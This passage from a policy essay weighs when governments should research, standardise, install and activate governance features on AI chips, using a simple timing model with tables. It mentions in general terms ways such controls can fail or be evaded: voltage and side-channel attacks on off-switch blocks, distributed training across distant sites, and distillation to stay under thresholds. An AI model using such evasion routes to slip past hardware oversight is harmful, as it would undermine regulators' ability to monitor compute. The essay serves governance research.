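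But a lack of foreign memory chips could shrink that share first. Suppose all Chinese designers together supply 2% of new AI compute at the start of 2028. Their output would have to grow 3.8-fold a year to reach 10% by 2032, or 3.1-fold a year to reach it by 2036. A closing date of 2032 therefore looks early, and 2036 looks possible but far from certain.

Ansari also lists two technical trends that are narrowing the window. Developers are learning to train models on chips that are far apart, and better algorithms need less compute to reach a given ability. These are weaker reasons to hurry than the spread of chipmaking. If new Chinese factories end the power to mandate features in 2036, a law passed in 2027 could still put features into chips before then. But if better algorithms let someone train a dangerous model on a few gaming cards in 2036, meters on data-centre chips will stop protecting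 against that danger then, no matter when the law was passed.

The case for starting early also needs a fourth premise, that whatever governments put in place while they have the power will survive until the need date. Chips don't last that long. Suppose a mandate reaches every new chip until 2036, when designers outside it capture 30% of new supply. If supply is still growing 2.5-fold a year, coverage will drop from nearly 100% to about 73% in two and a half years, because the fast turnover that spreads a feature can dilute it just as quickly. For a need date in 2045, installing meters in 2030 helps only if the countries that make chips in the 2040s still want to include them. A standard that those countries helped to write might last until then.

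### The case for waiting

Waiting gives engineers time to find flaws in designs before anyone builds them into millions of chips. For example, Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for each off-switch block. Ansari thinks this is tight once designers add circuits to detect voltage attacks and to hide the electrical traces that can reveal a secret key. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found that such protection takes up area, power and design effort. If a government had required the published design straight away, it might have got blocks that a moderately well-equipped attacker could defeat.

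A secure design can also become obsolete. In 2022 and 2023, limits on how chips connect seemed a promising way to prevent large training runs. Since then, companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers scattered across continents. One of them, INTELLECT-1, exchanged data between sites only about once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can produce models that keep up with the leading ones, but if a limit on connections took six years to spread, developers could have learned to work around it by then.

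A meter specified today might also count the wrong operations for a treaty signed in 2040. Most proposals would count operations during training, on the assumption that this is when a model gains its dangerous abilities. But developers now also improve results by running a finished model for longer on each question. They can also train a large model, keep it private, and use its answers to train a smaller one that falls below a legal threshold. Ansari finds almost no published work on governing the use of finished models through hardware.

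Cheaper computing could make governance features less useful even if their designs stay current. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023) raises the possibility that a home computer will eventually be able to train a model that once required a supercomputer, perhaps within a decade or two, or between about 2033 and 2043. Tracking every dangerous collection of chips would then be both impractical and invasive. A feature built early but not needed until 2050 would therefore have lost some of its value by the time it was needed, though probably not all, since it would still cover the largest clusters.

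The last argument for waiting is that the money could be invested elsewhere in the meantime. If a fund earns 5% a year after inflation, $10 million becomes $13.4 million in six years, and by then researchers may know better how to spend it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* notes that earlier studies recommended investing now to spend more later, but argues that funders should probably be spending more now. It names the FTX Foundation as one of the most important funders. The foundation collapsed along with FTX in November 2022, so funders who wait also risk losing the money before they spend it.

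*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives three general reasons to prefer early work: nobody knows when a risk will arrive, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people are likely to work on the problem later. A researcher usually adds more to a field of ten people than to a field of a thousand. The paper also argues that people may be underinvesting in preparing for scenarios where AI comes soon, because there will be no time to deal with those later. For AI chips, that is an argument for firmware and attached hardware, since new silicon would arrive too late in such scenarios.

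### What updates can fix

FlexHEG's regular updates are one answer to the worry about obsolescence. O'Gara and colleagues also argue for flexibility. They write that research "cannot be purely reactive" because changes to AI hardware take so long to reach commercial production. They want researchers to create a set of tools that governments can choose whether to use, and they think this makes flexible mechanisms more valuable.

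Updates handle changes in policy better than improvements in attacks. If a treaty body wants to lower a limit from 10<sup>27</sup> operations to 10<sup>26</sup>, or to start counting the operations of finished models, an update may be enough. But an update cannot add a missing sensor or strengthen an enclosure. Ansari cites a warning from an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, that some security hardware has a particular encryption method built into its circuits. If someone breaks that method, the owner has to replace the hardware.

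### What one year is worth

A simple model can show how these arguments depend on the need date. It is an illustration with assumed numbers. Suppose a feature has a total lead time of six years and helps only if it is ready before the need date. If a government starts now, the feature helps as long as the need date is more than six years away. If it starts a year from now, the need date has to be more than seven years away. The year's delay matters only if the need date falls between the two:

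gain from starting one year earlier = probability that the need date is between L and L + 1 years away

Here L is the total lead time. The model also needs a probability for each possible need date. A lognormal distribution is a reasonable choice because it allows no negative waits and has a long tail of late dates, much like the forecasts Ord collects. A parameter called sigma sets its spread. A sigma of 0.8 gives an 80% chance that the true wait is between about 0.36 and 2.8 times the median, or 5 to 39 years for a median of 14 years.

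| Median wait until the need date | Chance of being ready, starting now | Chance of being ready, starting in a year | Gain from the earlier start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.5% | 5.9% | 2.6 points |
| 6 years | 50.0% | 42.4% | 7.6 points |
| 14 years | 85.5% | 80.7% | 4.8 points |
| 30 years | 97.8% | 96.6% | 1.2 points |

The chance of being ready rises steadily as the expected wait gets longer, which supports the optimists about slow features. But the gain from starting a year earlier peaks when the median wait is about six and a half years, close to the lead time. The gain is small at a median of two years, because the feature will probably be late anyway, and at 30 years, because it will probably be early anyway.

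Early investment becomes more worthwhile if someone's median moves from 2 years to 14, with a gain of 4.8 points instead of 2.6, but less worthwhile if the median moves from 14 years to 30. "Long timelines" could describe either change, which is one reason people who use the phrase reach opposite conclusions.

The model also allows a comparison between investing now and leaving the money in a fund for a year. With a median timeline of six years, waiting a year loses 15% of the feature's expected value, since the chance of being ready falls from 50% to 42.4%. With a median of 14 years, waiting loses about 6%, and with 30 years, about 1%. If the fund earns 5% a year, waiting starts to look better at a median slightly above 14 years. This comparison is generous to waiting because it assumes that 5% more money can do 5% more good, when a larger budget in 2035 would not make a chip project much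 shorter.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows the gain from starting one year earlier, in percentage points, when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Median 2 years | Median 6 years | Median 14 years | Median 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model, six-year lead time | 2.6 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Lead time of 2 years | 19.4 | 10.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Lead time of 4 years | 6.7 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
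| Lead time of 10 years | 0.6 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Wider uncertainty (sigma of 1.3) | 3.1 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Usefulness falls 5% a year once the feature is ready | 2.3 | 5.9 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Each year of earlier use is worth 2% of the feature's value on the need date | 2.8 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

Firmware typically has a lead time of two years, attached hardware four years, and new silicon ten years when supply is flat. Someone who expects to wait two years should concentrate on firmware, where an earlier start gains 19.4 points. Someone who expects to wait 30 years gains ten times as much from starting earlier on new silicon as from starting earlier on firmware.

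Slower growth in the supply of chips lengthens the lead time. Whether that makes an earlier start more valuable depends on how long it is expected to be before the feature is needed. If the median estimate is 30 years, the gain from starting earlier rises from 1.2 to 2.0 points when the lead time goes from six years to ten. If the median is 14 years, the gain barely changes. If it is six years, the gain falls by half, because with the longer lead time the feature will probably be late whatever the government does.

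Slow growth in the chip supply and long timelines may also go together. More compute has driven much of AI's progress, so if the supply of chips stopped growing, dangerous AI might take longer to arrive, but coverage would take longer too. The ten-year row is therefore the right one for people who expect dangerous AI in the 2040s because they think compute will run short, and they have less time to spare than it seems from their forecast.

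The row with wider uncertainty is closer to the spread of Ord's own forecast. In that row, moving the median from 2 years to 30 changes the gain much less, because someone that unsure assigns some probability to every date. This supports Ord's advice not to dismiss slow or quick projects based on a single median.

Decay matters most on long timelines. An earlier start usually means relying on an older design when the feature is needed. If a feature loses 5% of its remaining usefulness every year and the median timeline is 30 years, starting a year earlier does slightly more harm through decay than good through earlier readiness. This calculation assumes that governments never revise their first design. Updates would bring the result back towards the basic model.

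Benefits before the need date make an early start more worthwhile. A feature that catches smugglers or protects customers' secrets is useful as soon as it works, so starting a year earlier adds a year of use. If each such year is worth 2% of the feature's value on the need date, the gain for a median of 30 years rises from 1.2 to 3.2 points. Installing a feature long before it is essential is therefore easier to justify if owners or officials would use it anyway.

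The model does not account for governments' fading power to mandate features. If that power might disappear within a decade, a government that waits may never get the feature, which would make an early start more valuable on long timelines. But by the fourth premise, this benefit applies only to investments that outlast the power.

### Research

The case for starting now is strongest for research, because it costs little and shortens every later project. If finished research and a ready specification cut the total lead time from eight years to six, the chance of being ready would rise from 36% to 50% for a median wait of six years, from 76% to 86% for 14 years, and from 95% to 98% for 30 years. Even a much smaller improvement could justify several more projects the size of flexHEG.

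Research also trains people to do more research. Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Forethought similarly argues that some work for long timelines has to start early, because researchers train other researchers and knowledge accumulates. By contrast, if an engineer spends five years fitting an enclosure to today's server racks, those racks may no longer be in use by the time governments want the enclosure.

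Ansari advises governments to fund the research rather than pass laws that assume it has already succeeded, because an unenforceable rule damages the regulator's credibility. That advice suits long timelines, but if timelines are short, a government might reasonably risk writing the rule while engineers are still developing the technology.

### Standards

Standards also benefit from a head start, because negotiations between rivals are hard to speed up. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard, based on existing technology and better than nothing, and then work towards a permanent one. They describe three ways to make the permanent standard trustworthy:

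- Governments could review an existing design and ask for a justification of every choice in it. This is the cheapest way, but commercial chipmakers work under pressure to release products quickly, so their designs may have weaknesses.
- Engineers from rival countries could design the hardware together from the beginning. A hidden backdoor would be difficult to slip in, because each side would have to explain its choices to the other.
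- Each bloc could supply its own security processor for the same chip. The device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs. For the enclosure, each bloc could build one, with one inside the other.

The last option adds cost, and Aarne and Petrie give the example of security measures rising from 5% to 10% of overhead. But it needs the least trust, so governments might choose it if they had to act quickly. A joint design probably takes longest, so it is possible only if the features aren't needed until later.

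Ansari recommends that countries start coordinating now on chip registries, checks on who rents compute, and hardware security specifications. An early standard can go out of date, but revising a document costs far less than replacing chips. The greater risk is that companies build products around an early standard and make it hard to change, so the standard should specify the basic functions and leave the thresholds open.

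### Installation

Installation is the hardest investment to justify on long timelines, because chips wear out. Suppose a chip with a dormant meter goes on sale three years from now and runs for six years. If the median wait is six years, there is a 50% chance that the need date will fall while the chip is in use. With a median of 14 years, the chance is 26%, and with 30 years it is 6%. These figures are slightly too low, because a treaty might need readings for years after the need date. But someone who expects a 30-year wait should assume that the first few generations of metered chips will go out of use without anyone reading their meters.

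Installing features early could still be worthwhile if they cost very little per chip, which is plausible for a secure key and a trustworthy counter but not yet for a tamper-proof enclosure. It could also be worthwhile as practice, because designers who have already put a basic feature through a full chip project could add a stronger one sooner. A government could therefore require the cheap features now and set a date to review the expensive ones.

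Waiting to install governance features until the danger is obvious would be risky. Ord warns that the uncertainty about timelines is unlikely to clear up before events are under way, and by then only blunt responses will be left.

### Activation

Activation can wait longest, because it may take only weeks once the servers, staff and legal powers are in place. Even if preparing them took two years, starting a year earlier would gain 0.2 points for a median wait of 30 years. Activating early also brings the risks of abuse and faults forward by years while adding almost no protection.

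The exception is a feature that is already useful. Location verification helps catch smugglers now, so officials have a reason to turn it on whatever they think about dangerous AI. Other features would be worth testing early in a small trial on volunteers' chips, because a meter that nobody has switched on could take even longer to get working than NVIDIA's confidential computing did.
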